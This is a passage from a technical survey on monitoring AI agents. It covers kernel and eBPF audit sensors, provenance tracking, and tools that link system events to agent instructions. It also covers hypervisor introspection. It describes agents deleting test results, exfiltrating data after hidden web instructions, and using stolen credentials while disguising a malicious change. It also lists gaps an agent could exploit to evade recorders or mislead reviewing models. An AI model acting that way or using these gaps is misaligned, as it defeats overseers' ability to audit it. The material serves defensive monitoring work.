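Several widely used security tools work this way. Falco, created by Sysdig, compares a stream of system calls and other events with rules and raises an alert when one matches. Tracee, from Aqua Security, combines event collection with detection rules. Tetragon, part of the Cilium networking project, can also block an operation or kill the process behind it. To log system calls, Sekar and colleagues had to name individual hooks and argument types in Tetragon, but only had to list the calls in Tracee. They also found no way to make Tetragon log the array of arguments passed to a program when it starts, although Tetragon's own process events include the command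 line.

These are mainly detection tools, so by default they report only selected events. The lack of a Falco alert about the deleted results may mean only that no rule covered the deletion. An operator who wants evidence for a later investigation has to configure such a tool to record ordinary events as well as suspicious ones.

### Choosing where to attach

The kernel offers several kinds of hook. Tracepoints are fixed places that kernel developers marked for observation. Some mark the entry and exit of each system call, and others mark events inside the kernel, such as the start of a process. A sensor can also attach to most kernel functions. Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks are the places where the kernel calls a security component, such as SELinux, to check whether a process may use a file, a socket (a communication endpoint) or another object.

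| Attachment point | Advantage | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| System-call entry and exit | Includes the return value and refused attempts, and changes little between kernel versions | File names come from the program's memory, and some operations have no system call of their own |
| Tracepoint inside the kernel | Uses the kernel's own data | Covers only the events developers marked |
| Kernel function | Can give both the object and the outcome | Functions change between kernel versions |
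| LSM hook | Identifies the actual object, by whatever route the process reached it | Runs before the outcome, and often not at all if ordinary file permissions already refused the request |

A program passes a file name to a system call as an address in the program's memory. The kernel copies the name from that address and uses its copy. If a sensor separately reads the name as the call enters the kernel, another thread of the program may change it between the two reads. The log would then contain a name that the kernel never used, and would fail the requirement of truth at capture. Reading the name when the call exits has the same weakness. The sensor's read can also fail if the page of memory holding the name isn't loaded, because most eBPF programs cannot wait for the kernel to fetch it.

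The remedy is to record the kernel's copy, or the object the kernel found with it. Linux Audit takes the `name` in its PATH records from the kernel's copy. An LSM hook can record the object, because the kernel has usually resolved the name to a particular file by the time the hook runs. Recording the object also removes an ambiguity with containers, where `/results.xml` can be a different file in each one. eAudit reads arguments at the system-call tracepoints, so the file names it records lack this protection. Sekar and colleagues chose those tracepoints because they work on most distributions without changes, whereas Ubuntu, for example, did not enable LSM hooks for eBPF by default.

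The choice of hook also determines how complete the log is. Linux's io_uring interface lets a program place requests in memory it shares with the kernel, which can carry out many of them after a single system call. A program that opens a file this way never makes the usual system call to open it. Linux Audit therefore has separate rules for io_uring, and an operator who writes only ordinary system-call rules will miss these operations. *Agent-Warden*, an eBPF recorder for agents, does not cover io_uring. An LSM hook for opening files runs whether the program uses io_uring or the usual system call, because both lead to the same check inside the kernel. Operators who don't need io_uring can disable it on recent kernels.

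LSM hooks capture only part of a program's access to memory-mapped files. A program can ask the kernel to make a file appear as part of its memory, then read or change the contents with ordinary processor instructions. A hook runs when the program creates the mapping, but not on each later access, so a recorder can log only that the process was able to read or write the file from then on.

LSM hooks are less reliable for recording outcomes, because an operation can pass the security check and still fail, for example when the disk is full. A log based on the check alone would then include a write that never took place. Agent-Warden instead attaches to the return of the relevant kernel functions and records a read or write only if at least one byte moved. This omits refused attempts, which an auditor may want to see. In Red Hat's example, ordinary permissions prevented the user from reading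 the file, and the system-call record preserves the attempt with `success=no`. A recorder that has to cover both attempts and effects needs more than one kind of hook.

### Whole-system provenance

An auditor who finds the outside connection in the build log will want to know what data the script could have sent. The connection record doesn't contain the data, but earlier records may show which files the process had read. Whole-system provenance organises kernel events into a graph to answer such questions. Processes, files and connections are the nodes, and each transfer of data or control is an edge with a direction and a time. The auditor starts at the connection and follows the edges backwards to the script, the files it read, and the processes that wrote those files.

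Hi-Fi, the recorder Pohly and colleagues described in 2012, collects these events at LSM hooks. Linux could then run only one full security module, so Hi-Fi took the place of a module such as SELinux. Linux Provenance Modules, the framework by Bates and colleagues, adds a separate set of hooks beside the security ones, so an operator can run both. These hooks come after the permission checks, so refused requests don't appear as data transfers. CamFlow, a later system, uses LSM hooks and hooks for network packets, and lets the operator restrict recording to selected processes and files. It creates a new version of a node when data flows into that node, which prevents cycles in the graph when two processes repeatedly exchange data.

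Processes have separate memory, so one can pass data to another only through something the kernel provides, such as a file, a pipe, a socket or shared memory. The kernel must check permission before a process uses any of these. If a hook accompanies every check and the recorder stores an edge at every hook, the graph should contain every path that data can take.

The argument's weak premise is that hooks designed for access control also mark every flow of data. Checking permission when a process opens a file is enough to enforce a policy, but the data may move much later, or never. When processes share memory, the recorder must assume that data flows between them continuously. The argument also excludes covert channels, in which one process signals to another through, for example, the timing of its activity.

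Researchers also disagree about whether the extra coverage is worth its drawbacks. Hi-Fi, Linux Provenance Modules and CamFlow can all record some kernel events that no system call caused directly. Sekar and colleagues argue that nobody has established how useful those events are for detecting long-running intrusions. They also point out that of the systems that modify the kernel, only CamFlow was available for kernels from the previous ten years. For many operators, a slightly narrower recorder that runs on their current kernel will be better.

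A complete graph can still show too many dependencies. If a process reads ten files and then writes one, the graph connects the output to all ten, because the kernel has no information about which bytes the program used. Researchers call the resulting growth in dependencies "dependence explosion". Agents are particularly prone to it because a harness such as OpenClaw's gateway can run for weeks, read many files and start many commands. Everything it writes on the last day then appears to depend on everything it read before. Some recorders follow individual pieces of data through a program, but according to Sekar and colleagues this slows the system by a factor of two to ten. Others divide a long-running process into separate units of work, which for an agent might correspond to tool calls.

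*Agent-Warden* applies a small version of this approach to agents. It marks the agent's process, and the mark spreads by four rules: a new process inherits it from its parent, a file gets it when a marked process writes to the file, a process gets it by reading a marked file, and a parent gets it when a marked child exits. Agent-Warden does not interpret the agent's instructions, whereas AgentSight, another eBPF tool, tries to match kernel events to the agent's exchanges with its model.

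In the main test, a script started by an agent wrote a temporary file and another process renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script on the same machine later read the renamed file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a product that traces events inside applications, had no record of these last steps because nobody had instrumented the monitoring script. Both versions of Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 of their runs on each of two computers. Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of a separate test that repeated a cycle of process and file operations 1,000 times.

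The developers built the chain to exercise their rules, so the test shows that the approach is feasible, but not that it covers everything an agent might do. The fourth rule also marks parents that never used their child's output. Agent-Warden keeps file marks in memory, so it can lose them when the machine restarts or the kernel frees memory.

### The cost of recording, and the events collectors lose

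A recorder can attach to every necessary hook and still lose most events before they reach the log. Sekar and colleagues tested several collectors for such losses, using roughly the same list of 80 system calls where the tool allowed it. One benchmark imitated a mail server's file operations, and another repeatedly started a tiny program, as a shell script does.

On the unmodified mail benchmark, CamFlow lost about 66% of the relevant events and ProvBPF, a research system that uses an extended form of eBPF, lost about 98%. Both needed particular kernels and so ran in a virtual machine, which makes the comparison with the other systems inexact. Sysdig recorded everything only when the benchmark was slowed by about three times. Linux Audit lost nothing but made the two benchmarks run about five and eight times slower, probably because the kernel can make a program wait when the audit queue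 is full.

eAudit, the collector that they then built, reduces the work for each event in two ways. It uses a compact format, with one byte for the type of event and short forms for small numbers. A system-call record averaged 17 bytes in the mail benchmark, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for Linux Audit. It also sends events in batches. Each processor core collects records in a small buffer of its own, which needs no coordination with the other cores, and passes them to the shared ring buffer as one message. The kernel wakes the reader program only after several messages.

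A simple model shows why batching helps. Let b be the time needed to gather and store one event, q the time to place a message in the ring buffer, and s the time to wake the reader. If each message holds p events and the kernel wakes the reader after every w messages, the average cost per event is:

b + q/p + s/(wp)

On the 12-core computer used to test eAudit, each message took about 0.8 microseconds (q) and each wake-up about 2.9 (s). Without batching, these two steps would add 3.7 microseconds to every system call, limiting the collector to roughly 270,000 calls a second. With eAudit's defaults of 100 events per message and one wake-up for every eight messages, they add about 0.01 microseconds per call.

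Larger batches also leave more events waiting in memory, up to (N + w)p of them on a machine with N cores. Sekar and colleagues therefore chose w to minimise the product of the batching overhead and the number of waiting events. This product is smallest at w = √(Ns/q), which is between six and seven on both of their test machines, and it changes little for w between five and ten. eAudit also forwards the most security-critical calls immediately, which shortens their exposure window.

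eAudit lost no events in any of their tests, including one that generated about 17 million system calls a second. With batching disabled, it lost up to 60%. Sysdig lost more than 95% in the worst case, and Tracee and Tetragon each lost about 90% on the mail benchmark. For a build, the most relevant test is probably the compilation of the Linux kernel, which spends most of its time computing and makes relatively few system calls. Sysdig kept up with it for the most part, but Tracee and Tetragon still lost a significant share.

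The next table gives the processor time that each collector used, as a percentage of the time that the benchmark itself used.

| Collector | Mail-server benchmark | Process-starting benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 4% | 5% |
| CamFlow | 50% | 39% |
| Sysdig | 65% | 57% |
| Tracee | 270% | 184% |
| Tetragon | 694% | 615% |
| Linux Audit | 900% | 118% |

Collectors that dropped events, CamFlow in particular, look better in these figures than they should because they did less work. The comparison may also be unfair to Tetragon, which probably wasn't designed to log every system call continuously. Users notice elapsed time more than processor time, and eAudit increased the elapsed time of the four more ordinary benchmarks by 5.8% on average. With the three tests designed to make as many system calls as possible, the average was about 18%.

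The developers took these measurements themselves, on machines with at most 12 cores. Later work supports the general finding that loss is common. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) reused eAudit's stress tests to compare Nitro, a recorder that adds cryptographic protection, with other systems, and measured losses of 31% to 98% in those other systems.

*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists CamFlow among the collectors that use more processing power to avoid losing events, and Linux Audit among those that drop events under load. Sekar and colleagues observed almost the reverse. Settings such as the audit queue's waiting time can change the result, so an operator should measure loss on the agent's real workload, using a program that makes a known number of calls.

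### Windows and macOS

Many agents run on personal computers, where the kernel's recording interfaces are different. Event Tracing for Windows passes events from providers, including the Windows kernel, through buffered sessions to programs that read them. The kernel's events cover processes, files and network connections. Microsoft's free tool Sysmon writes some of this activity to the Windows event log, and an operator can configure it to record file deletions and keep a copy of each deleted file. An administrator can stop most tracing sessions. Microsoft reserves one sensitive source of events for security products that run as protected processes, but it has long declined to treat the separation between administrators and the kernel as a security boundary.

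Apple's Endpoint Security, available since macOS 10.15, delivers events about processes and files to a program outside the kernel. It can notify the program of an operation or wait for the program's permission before the operation goes ahead. The program needs Apple's authorisation, administrator rights and the user's approval. Each message carries a sequence number, so the program can detect missed events. Endpoint Security would cover the deletion of the results file but not the internet connection, for which macOS has a separate network framework.

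### Protecting the sensor from an administrator

An intruder at level 2 can normally stop or reconfigure an eBPF sensor as easily as auditd. The most effective defence is to run the agent without administrator rights, so that it can't change the audit rules, stop another account's services, or load eBPF programs that observe or interfere with the whole machine. The agent also can't install software on the host, but an operator can install the necessary packages in advance or let the agent install them in a virtual machine that contains nothing else.

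Linux can also lock the audit rules. After an administrator sets the option `-e 2`, the kernel refuses and logs every attempt to change the audit configuration until the machine restarts. Ubuntu's manual recommends making this the last command in the rules file. The lock does not protect auditd or its log file, and an administrator can still change the rules by editing the rules file and restarting the machine. The restart should leave a visible break in the records, particularly in copies on another machine.

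The lock may also be weaker than its description suggests. Red Hat's *Why are audit watch rules removed when the immutable flag is set?* describes a machine that lost file rules while the lock was on. The kernel logged each removal, so an operator can set an alert for these entries.

By default, current Linux kernels refuse eBPF programs from accounts without special privileges, and an administrator can lock that setting until the next restart. This doesn't constrain an administrator, who could stop the sensor or load another program that interferes with it. Signed loading addresses that case by letting the kernel check a cryptographic signature when someone loads an eBPF program. The check alone doesn't exclude unsigned programs, so the operator also needs a security policy that refuses them. Linux has supported signed loading only since version 6.18, released in late 2025, and many machines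 in service therefore lack it.

Kernel lockdown defends the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Linux has included it since version 5.4, and several major distributions enable it when the computer starts with Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of boot software. Its integrity mode blocks the usual ways an administrator could change the running kernel, such as loading an unsigned module or writing directly to kernel memory. The stricter confidentiality mode also prevents administrators from reading kernel memory, but this blocks many eBPF sensors, which need to read it too. Most operators who depend on such a sensor will therefore want integrity mode. Neither mode prevents an administrator from stopping the sensor's reader program.

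Lockdown doesn't help against a flaw in the kernel. An intruder who reaches level 3 can alter the hooks, the data that the sensor reads or the queue that holds its events, so even an unmodified sensor may produce a false log. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) adds that once an intruder compromises the operating system, unprotected logs still on the machine can no longer be relied on either.

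## Matching kernel records to the agent's instructions

In the build repair, the kernel's audit log contains the deletion and the outside connection, but only the transcript contains the instruction to run the script. To bridge this semantic gap between system calls and instructions, an auditor has to match lines in one record to lines in the other. A wrong match can lead the auditor to blame the wrong instruction or the wrong agent.

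Three recent eBPF tools try to automate at least part of this matching. AgentSight infers the links from clues such as timing. AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden instead mark processes and files inside the kernel, and pass the marks on when one process starts another or reads its files.

### How AgentSight joins the two records

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe in *AgentSight* that agent programs change quickly, but that almost all of them reach their model over the network and act through the kernel. AgentSight records at both places without changing the agent's code.

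The traffic between the harness and the model is normally encrypted, so little can be read from the packets. But the harness has to hold the text unencrypted just before sending it and just after receiving it. AgentSight copies the text at those moments by placing probes on two functions in the encryption library, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`. Providers often send a response in small pieces, which a program outside the kernel puts back together.

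Other probes record when programs start, which files they open and which connections they make. To limit the volume, a filter in the kernel follows the creation of processes and passes on only events from the agent and its descendants. AgentSight then uses three clues to link these events to the model's responses:

- **Process ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the event came shortly after a response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
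- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

Finally, AgentSight prompts a second language model to review the joined events as a security analyst would. This model returns an explanation and a confidence score. It runs separately from the agent, so its verdict may arrive after the agent has done damage.

In the build repair, suppose the model's response asks the harness to run `check.sh`, and that the response arrives 212 milliseconds before the deletion.

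| Kernel event | Time after the response | Ancestry | Text shared with the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shell starts `check.sh` | 30 ms | Child of the harness | `check.sh` |
| `rm` deletes `results.xml` | 212 ms | Child of the script | None |
| `curl` opens the connection | 455 ms | Child of the script | None |

All three events match on time and ancestry with a 500-millisecond window. If the window is 100 milliseconds, only the first matches on time, and the other two can be matched only by their descent from the script. The response doesn't include the deleted file's name or the outside address, because both are inside the script.

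If the model had written the script a minute before running it, the command's arguments would match the earlier response and its timing would match the later one. Both links would be correct, since the earlier response created the command and the later one ran it. If a test suite ran for four minutes before the deletion, the deletion would fall outside any time window. Process ancestry would still link it to the script, but Zheng and colleagues give no rule for weighing the clues when they conflict.

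A correct join also can't establish what the user intended. It can show that a particular response led to the deletion, and the captured prompt can show what the model had read by then, but neither shows which part of that text the model was following.

### What the tests of AgentSight measured

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three developer tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

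| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average increase is 2.9%. Three runs are few for tasks that wait on a remote model, and the study doesn't report how much the runs varied. The 4.9% increase is 1.1 seconds, which a slow response from the model could easily account for. *AgentLoupe* later timed AgentSight on three similar tasks, with five runs each, and found increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. These also average 2.9%, so the overhead does seem to be small.

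There is much less evidence about the links themselves. In the security test, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a C program. The program's documentation led the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The reviewing model gave a high attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

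Merging 521 events into 37 makes the log much easier to read but doesn't measure accuracy. The study doesn't report how many links were wrong or missing. It also has no harmless build for comparison, so it can't show whether the reviewing model would have raised an alarm there too. The study didn't test an agent that was trying to avoid detection. The paper claims that the three clues together "definitively establish causal relationships", but one successful case can't support a claim that strong.

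### Marks that stay with processes and files

AgentSight's filter drops any process that doesn't descend from the agent. Suppose the script in the build repair asks the system's scheduler to send the data an hour later. The scheduler was running before the agent started, so the process that sends the data isn't the agent's descendant, and the one-hour delay puts the send far outside the time window. The only remaining connection is the file that the agent wrote and the scheduler read.

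*AgentLoupe*, published in autumn 2026, preserves that connection with a numeric label, the `chain_id`. Like AgentSight, it copies text from the encryption library's functions. Inside the kernel, it searches the text for words that mark a request to a model or a response from one. When it recognises a new, independent prompt, it gives the thread that sent it a new `chain_id`.

A new process inherits the number from its parent. When a process with a number writes to a file, the number attaches to the file's inode, the kernel's record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove it. A process that later opens or executes the file receives the number. Sockets can also carry it from a sending process to a receiving one. Every event that AgentLoupe reports includes the number, so the program that assembles the log only has to group events by number.

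Without limits, one label could spread over the whole machine. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new chain at each independent prompt and records a reference to the old chain. It also blocks transfers that would replace a newer label with an older one or bring in a label from another session, and it logs each blocked transfer. The operator can set labels to expire and can exclude files that cause too much noise.

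The developers tested this on two cases. In one, an agent scheduled a script that opened a network connection an hour later. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries across five exchanges with the model, and linked the connection to the exchange that had produced the script. In the other, one session left a harmful instruction in a guidance file for coding agents, and a later session read and followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through that file. The developers state that AgentSight could not have made either link, which follows from its design, but they list a side-by-side test of such cases as future work.

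AgentLoupe increased the time needed to understand a repository by 4.5%, to write code by 8.0% and to compile it by 7.7%. When the developers turned off label passing, compilation took almost exactly as long as on the bare machine, which suggests that passing labels accounts for most of the added time. They have not measured how often a label spreads too far or fails to spread.

*Agent-Warden*, also from autumn 2026, doesn't read the model's traffic at all. Its mark records only whether a process or file has a connection to the monitored agent, and it spreads by the four rules for starting a process, writing, reading and exiting. The developers write the rules as one equation:

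τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here τ is a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each marked process or file. C is a table for the latest event, with a single 1 in the source's row and the destination's column. The symbol ⊗ means matrix multiplication with true and false in place of numbers, and ∨ means "or", so a mark stays once set.

In this example, the entries of τ represent the script, the results file and an unrelated monitoring program, in that order. At first only the script is marked, so τ is (1, 0, 0). When the script writes the file, τ becomes (1, 1, 0), and when the monitor reads the file, it becomes (1, 1, 1). If the monitor had read the file before the script wrote to it, the monitor would have stayed unmarked. The order of events affects the result, but the delay between them doesn't. In the developers' test, a background service tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after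 the agent's main work had finished, and Agent-Warden still linked the attempt to the agent.

Agent-Warden can store the marks in two ways. One version keeps them in a table indexed by process number. The kernel reuses these numbers, so Agent-Warden has to remove old entries, or an unrelated process could get an old mark. The other version attaches each mark to the kernel's record of the process or file, and the kernel discards both together.

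The second version makes cleanup simpler, but the measurements don't show that it is faster. On a desktop processor, it took slightly longer on average than the first, but the difference was smaller than the variation between rounds. On a slower ARM processor, the average times were the same.

### Inferred links compared with carried marks

| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
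| Basis of the link | Ancestry, time and matching text | A numbered label | A yes-or-no mark and a graph of events |
| Identifies the exchange with the model | Yes, by inference | Yes, from the label | No |
| Follows a file to an unrelated process | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likely source of false links | Events that happen close together | A process that opens a file without using it | A parent that ignores its child's output |
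| Published rate of wrong links | None | None | None |

Carried marks are better for delayed actions and for work that passes through files, but a mark shows only that influence was possible. AgentLoupe passes on a mark when a process opens a file, while Agent-Warden waits until the process has read at least one byte. Even then, the process may have ignored what it read. AgentSight's method needs less machinery in the kernel and may be enough for short commands the agent runs directly.

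Agent-Warden's fourth rule can spread marks particularly widely. When a process outlives its parent, Linux gives it a new parent, often the service that manages the whole machine. If the process then exits, Agent-Warden may mark that service, and under the first rule every process the service starts afterwards would inherit the mark. The developers acknowledge that this can mark the wrong parent.

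Both tools can also miss links. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF maps, which a restart normally clears, so it could lose the origin of a scheduled job that runs after a restart. Agent-Warden could lose it too, and it doesn't yet follow data through pipes, sockets or shared memory. An operator who depends on either tool should test it with a known chain of actions that resembles the agent's real work.

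A harness can avoid some of this guesswork by recording the links as it creates them. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime (the software in which an agent runs) that stores links from a model call through the tool and system request to the resulting event. The runtime also lists the evidence that a complete chain requires and flags what is missing, so an auditor can tell a broken chain from a complete one, which isn't possible with time-based matching. But the links cover only what passes through the runtime, which isn't designed to cover the whole machine.

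### Several agents on one machine

Process ancestry is less helpful when one harness runs several agents, because all their commands may descend from the same process and run under the same account. If two agents receive responses within half a second of each other and both then open the same file, all three of AgentSight's clues can fit either agent.

Zheng and colleagues used AgentSight to monitor six cooperating coding agents and collected 3,153 events after matching kernel records to the agents' instructions. They found agents waiting for one another and repeatedly retrying because of locked files. These findings are useful for improving the agents' performance as a team, but they did not check whether AgentSight had assigned each event to the right agent.

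AgentLoupe's labels should distinguish agents that use different threads, but many harnesses handle several conversations on one thread. One agent's command might then get the label from another agent's more recent prompt. The two case studies don't test this, since neither had agents working at the same time. Running each agent under its own account or in its own container is more dependable, because the kernel's ordinary records then distinguish them.

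Even if each action is attributed to the right agent, the instruction behind it may have come from another agent. In the OpenAI incident, the agents ran in separate sandboxes but exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that came, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. A kernel label on one of those machines would have ended at the network connection. The investigators instead had to match each message to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it.

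*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' behaviour, lists records that span several agents as an open problem. A practical partial measure is to make agents communicate only through a service that authenticates the sender and logs each message with an identifier. The receiving harness can then store that identifier with any tool call that follows.

### Whether the boundaries are tamper-proof

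Zheng and colleagues say AgentSight observes agents at "tamper-proof boundaries". That description fits the kernel probes only at level 1, because an administrator can normally remove them.

The claim is much weaker for the model's traffic. The kernel runs the probe, but the encryption function and the text belong to the agent's process. The record is complete only if the process encrypts its traffic with a function that the probe covers, and accurate only if the text in the process's memory matches the conversation that took place. An intruder at level 1 may be able to break both conditions.

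Coverage is difficult even with a cooperative agent. According to the documentation of eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, programs such as Claude Code contain their own copy of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to locate the library's functions inside each program. It can't trace the Cursor code editor this way, so it reads Cursor's session files instead. Some of AgentSight's reports also use session files when no recording exists. The agent may be able to change these files, so an auditor should check which source a report used.

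An operator can restore an independent record of the conversation by sending all model traffic through a proxy on another machine and blocking every other route to a model. The proxy decrypts the traffic and logs the text where the agent can't reach it. The log won't include which process made each request, so the operator still needs the probes or the harness to match requests to processes.

By default, AgentSight saves each recording as a database file in the directory where someone started it. If the agent's account owns that directory, the agent can normally delete the file, even if the file belongs to an administrator's account. The operator should save recordings in a directory that the agent can't write to.

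When an agent acts through a background service such as the scheduler, the kernel log may record every event without linking it to the agent. The same happens with a container service such as Docker, which starts containers on request, because their processes descend from the service rather than from the requester. An operator can deny the agent access to these services or log each request to them. If the agent needs them, the operator can give it its own virtual machine. Everything in that machine apart from routine system activity is then the agent's work, even if nobody can link an event to a particular instruction.

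### Language models as readers of the log

A joined log is still long, so AgentSight and AgentLoupe both pass it to a language model. This can make an investigation much faster. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions from the July 2026 intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents helped staff reconstruct the events in hours, when such work would usually take days.

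Neither tool's developers measured how often the reviewing model is wrong, but others have measured this for similar reviewers. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, replayed 149 recorded runs of agents doing office tasks, 81 of them unsafe. A reviewing model based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked every action and flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones.

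At these rates, most of the reviewer's alarms would be false if harmful runs were rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 were harmful, the reviewer would catch about eight and raise nearly 1,200 false alarms. The test may also have been easier than real use, because the researchers kept only runs on which two separate labels agreed. They also assumed that nobody could tamper with the traces. Those traces came from the agents' own software, so the rates may differ for kernel events.

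Some of the detections that Zhang and colleagues counted were requests the model's provider had blocked for harmful material, not judgments by the model. Without these, the detection rate could be as low as 64.2%. One request was blocked because of the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots. Hugging Face had the same problem when hosted models refused to process the attack log, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. An operator should prepare such a model in advance and have a person look into any refusal.

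Reviewing every action also means processing a lot of text. Zhang and colleagues used simple rules to select the actions worth checking, which reduced the text processed per run by 69%. The false alarm rate fell to 5.9%, but the detection rate also fell, to 72.8%. Some of the missed runs depended on mouse clicks, which the trace recorded only by the item's number on the page. The rules couldn't identify what the agent had clicked from that number, so the selection failed.

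A different model won't necessarily solve this. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples of good and bad behaviour in answers, code and reasoning. Across most of them, fewer misses came with more false alarms. The researchers also trained a small model on about 150,000 further examples. It improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to its training material, which is discouraging for detecting new kinds.

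The log can also mislead the model that reviews it, because it contains file names, commands and messages that the agent wrote, and perhaps the web page that hijacked the agent. The reviewing model may follow an instruction in that text or believe a harmless explanation. It did neither in AgentSight's one security test. Wijk and colleagues had worse results with the models they used at OpenAI. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code, and had given the change an innocuous description. The model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second model then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

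An operator can reduce this risk by giving the reviewing model no tools or credentials, and by separating the kernel's own fields from text the agent could have written. The model should also cite the number of each event it relies on, so a person can check the original entry. Ordinary software can answer factual questions, such as whether any process deleted `results.xml`, by searching the kernel log. The model is more useful for suggesting which events deserve a closer look and which instruction might explain them.

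## Recording from the hypervisor

If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the operator can add a recorder in the hypervisor. This recorder remains independent even after the agent takes over the guest's kernel. In the build repair, it would still capture the outgoing data and the changed disk blocks, but not the names of files or processes.

### What the hypervisor can record without the guest's help

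The hypervisor lets most of the guest's instructions run directly on the processor, so a virtual machine can be nearly as fast as a physical one. It keeps control by running the guest in a less privileged mode. When the guest attempts certain privileged operations, such as changing a control register, the processor stops the guest and transfers control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor carries out or refuses the operation and can log it before resuming the guest.

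Because the hypervisor carries out every request to the virtual disk and network card, it can record the position and contents of each disk write and every packet sent or received. If the operator gives the guest direct control of a physical device for speed, the hypervisor no longer handles each request to that device.

The hypervisor can also read any page of the guest's memory. If it marks a page read-only in its own tables, the processor stops the guest at the next attempt to write there, and the hypervisor can log the attempt. Each stop takes time, so this method suits pages that rarely change.

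Most system calls never reach the hypervisor. When the script asks to delete `results.xml`, the request goes to the guest's kernel, which runs inside the virtual machine along with the script. The hypervisor receives a request only when the kernel writes the change to the virtual disk. Linux usually holds such changes in memory for a few seconds first, so an auditor who relies on the disk record may date the deletion too late. A file that the script creates and deletes within those seconds may never reach the disk.

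The disk record is better than a kernel log for recovering deleted files. Deleting a file normally removes its name and marks its blocks as free, but doesn't immediately overwrite its contents. If the host keeps earlier copies of the virtual disk, an investigator may be able to recover the test results themselves, whereas Linux Audit would have preserved only the file's name and properties.

### Livewire and virtual machine introspection

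In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum coined the term "virtual machine introspection" for inspecting a virtual machine from outside to analyse the software running in it. They built a prototype called Livewire, which monitored a Linux guest through a modified version of the VMware Workstation hypervisor. Livewire was an intrusion detector, but a recorder could use the same method.

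Livewire's hypervisor provided the guest's memory and registers, and a separate translator turned them into operating-system objects such as processes. To list the guest's processes, a translator of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. It looks up, in the debugging information for the guest's kernel, where the first process record is in memory and how the kernel arranges the fields of each record.
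2. It uses the guest's page tables, which map addresses to pages of memory, to find the page that holds the record.
3. It reads the process's number and name.
4. It reads the address of the next record and repeats the procedure until it returns to the start of the list.

The same approach works for open files, because the kernel's data on each process points to them. The translator can list the files in a directory by reading the file system's structures from the virtual disk. Kernel versions arrange their data differently, so the translator has to match the guest's kernel version.

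One Livewire module, the "lie detector", compared the list of processes in the guest's memory with the list that the guest's own programs returned. If a process appeared only in memory, something in the guest was hiding it. This worked whichever part of the guest the intruder had changed. Garfinkel and Rosenblum worried that the lists might differ because Livewire had made them at slightly different times, but this caused no false alarms. They tested Livewire on publicly available attack tools, including rootkits, which conceal an intruder's presence. The lie detector worked especially well against the rootkits because all of them could hide processes.

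The lie detector ran at intervals. In the build repair, `rm` might run for only a few milliseconds, so a check every few seconds would almost certainly miss it. A hypervisor can stop the guest at every system call, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected this to be slow. They used immediate notifications only for rare events that clearly indicated misuse, such as a change to the kernel's code. These notifications caused no measurable slowdown when nothing triggered them. Introspection is therefore better for establishing a machine's state at a given moment than for keeping a continuous log of file deletions.

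A hypervisor can pause the guest to avoid losing events of the kinds it records, although this delays the agent's work. Livewire's hypervisor could pause the whole guest until the detector caught up or restarted. By contrast, many of the kernel collectors that Sekar and colleagues tested discarded events when they fell behind.

### When the guest's kernel misleads the translator

The translator identifies operating-system objects in raw memory by assuming that the guest's kernel still arranges its data in the expected way. An intruder at level 3 can change that arrangement. The translator may then read a table that the kernel no longer uses and produce a false list of objects from an accurate copy of memory. An auditor should therefore keep the raw pages as well as the list, so that someone can check the interpretation later.

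Some evidence doesn't rely on this assumption. The hypervisor can record packet destinations and the contents of disk writes whatever the guest's kernel does with its process list. Livewire could also search all of the guest's memory for text found in known attack tools. It sometimes found a tool before anyone had run it, because a copy remained in memory after the download. Short search terms caused false alarms, though. "Adore", the name of one rootkit, worked well for searching selected files but was too common for searching all of memory.

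An operator can also protect the data the translator relies on. Livewire's hypervisor marked the guest kernel's code and system call table as read-only, and halted the guest if anything tried to change them. This stopped every kernel backdoor in the tests from installing itself. The same protection doesn't work for process records, because the kernel legitimately changes them constantly. Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledged that many such structures remained unprotected, and said they had only tried to "raise the bar".

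The translator is exposed to attack because it reads data that the intruder may have written. Malformed data could crash it, trap it in an endless loop or even let the intruder take it over. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore ran it as a separate process that could do little more than read the guest's memory and registers, and set time limits on Livewire's checks. They also kept the translator apart from the hypervisor, whose compromise they called "a catastrophic failure".

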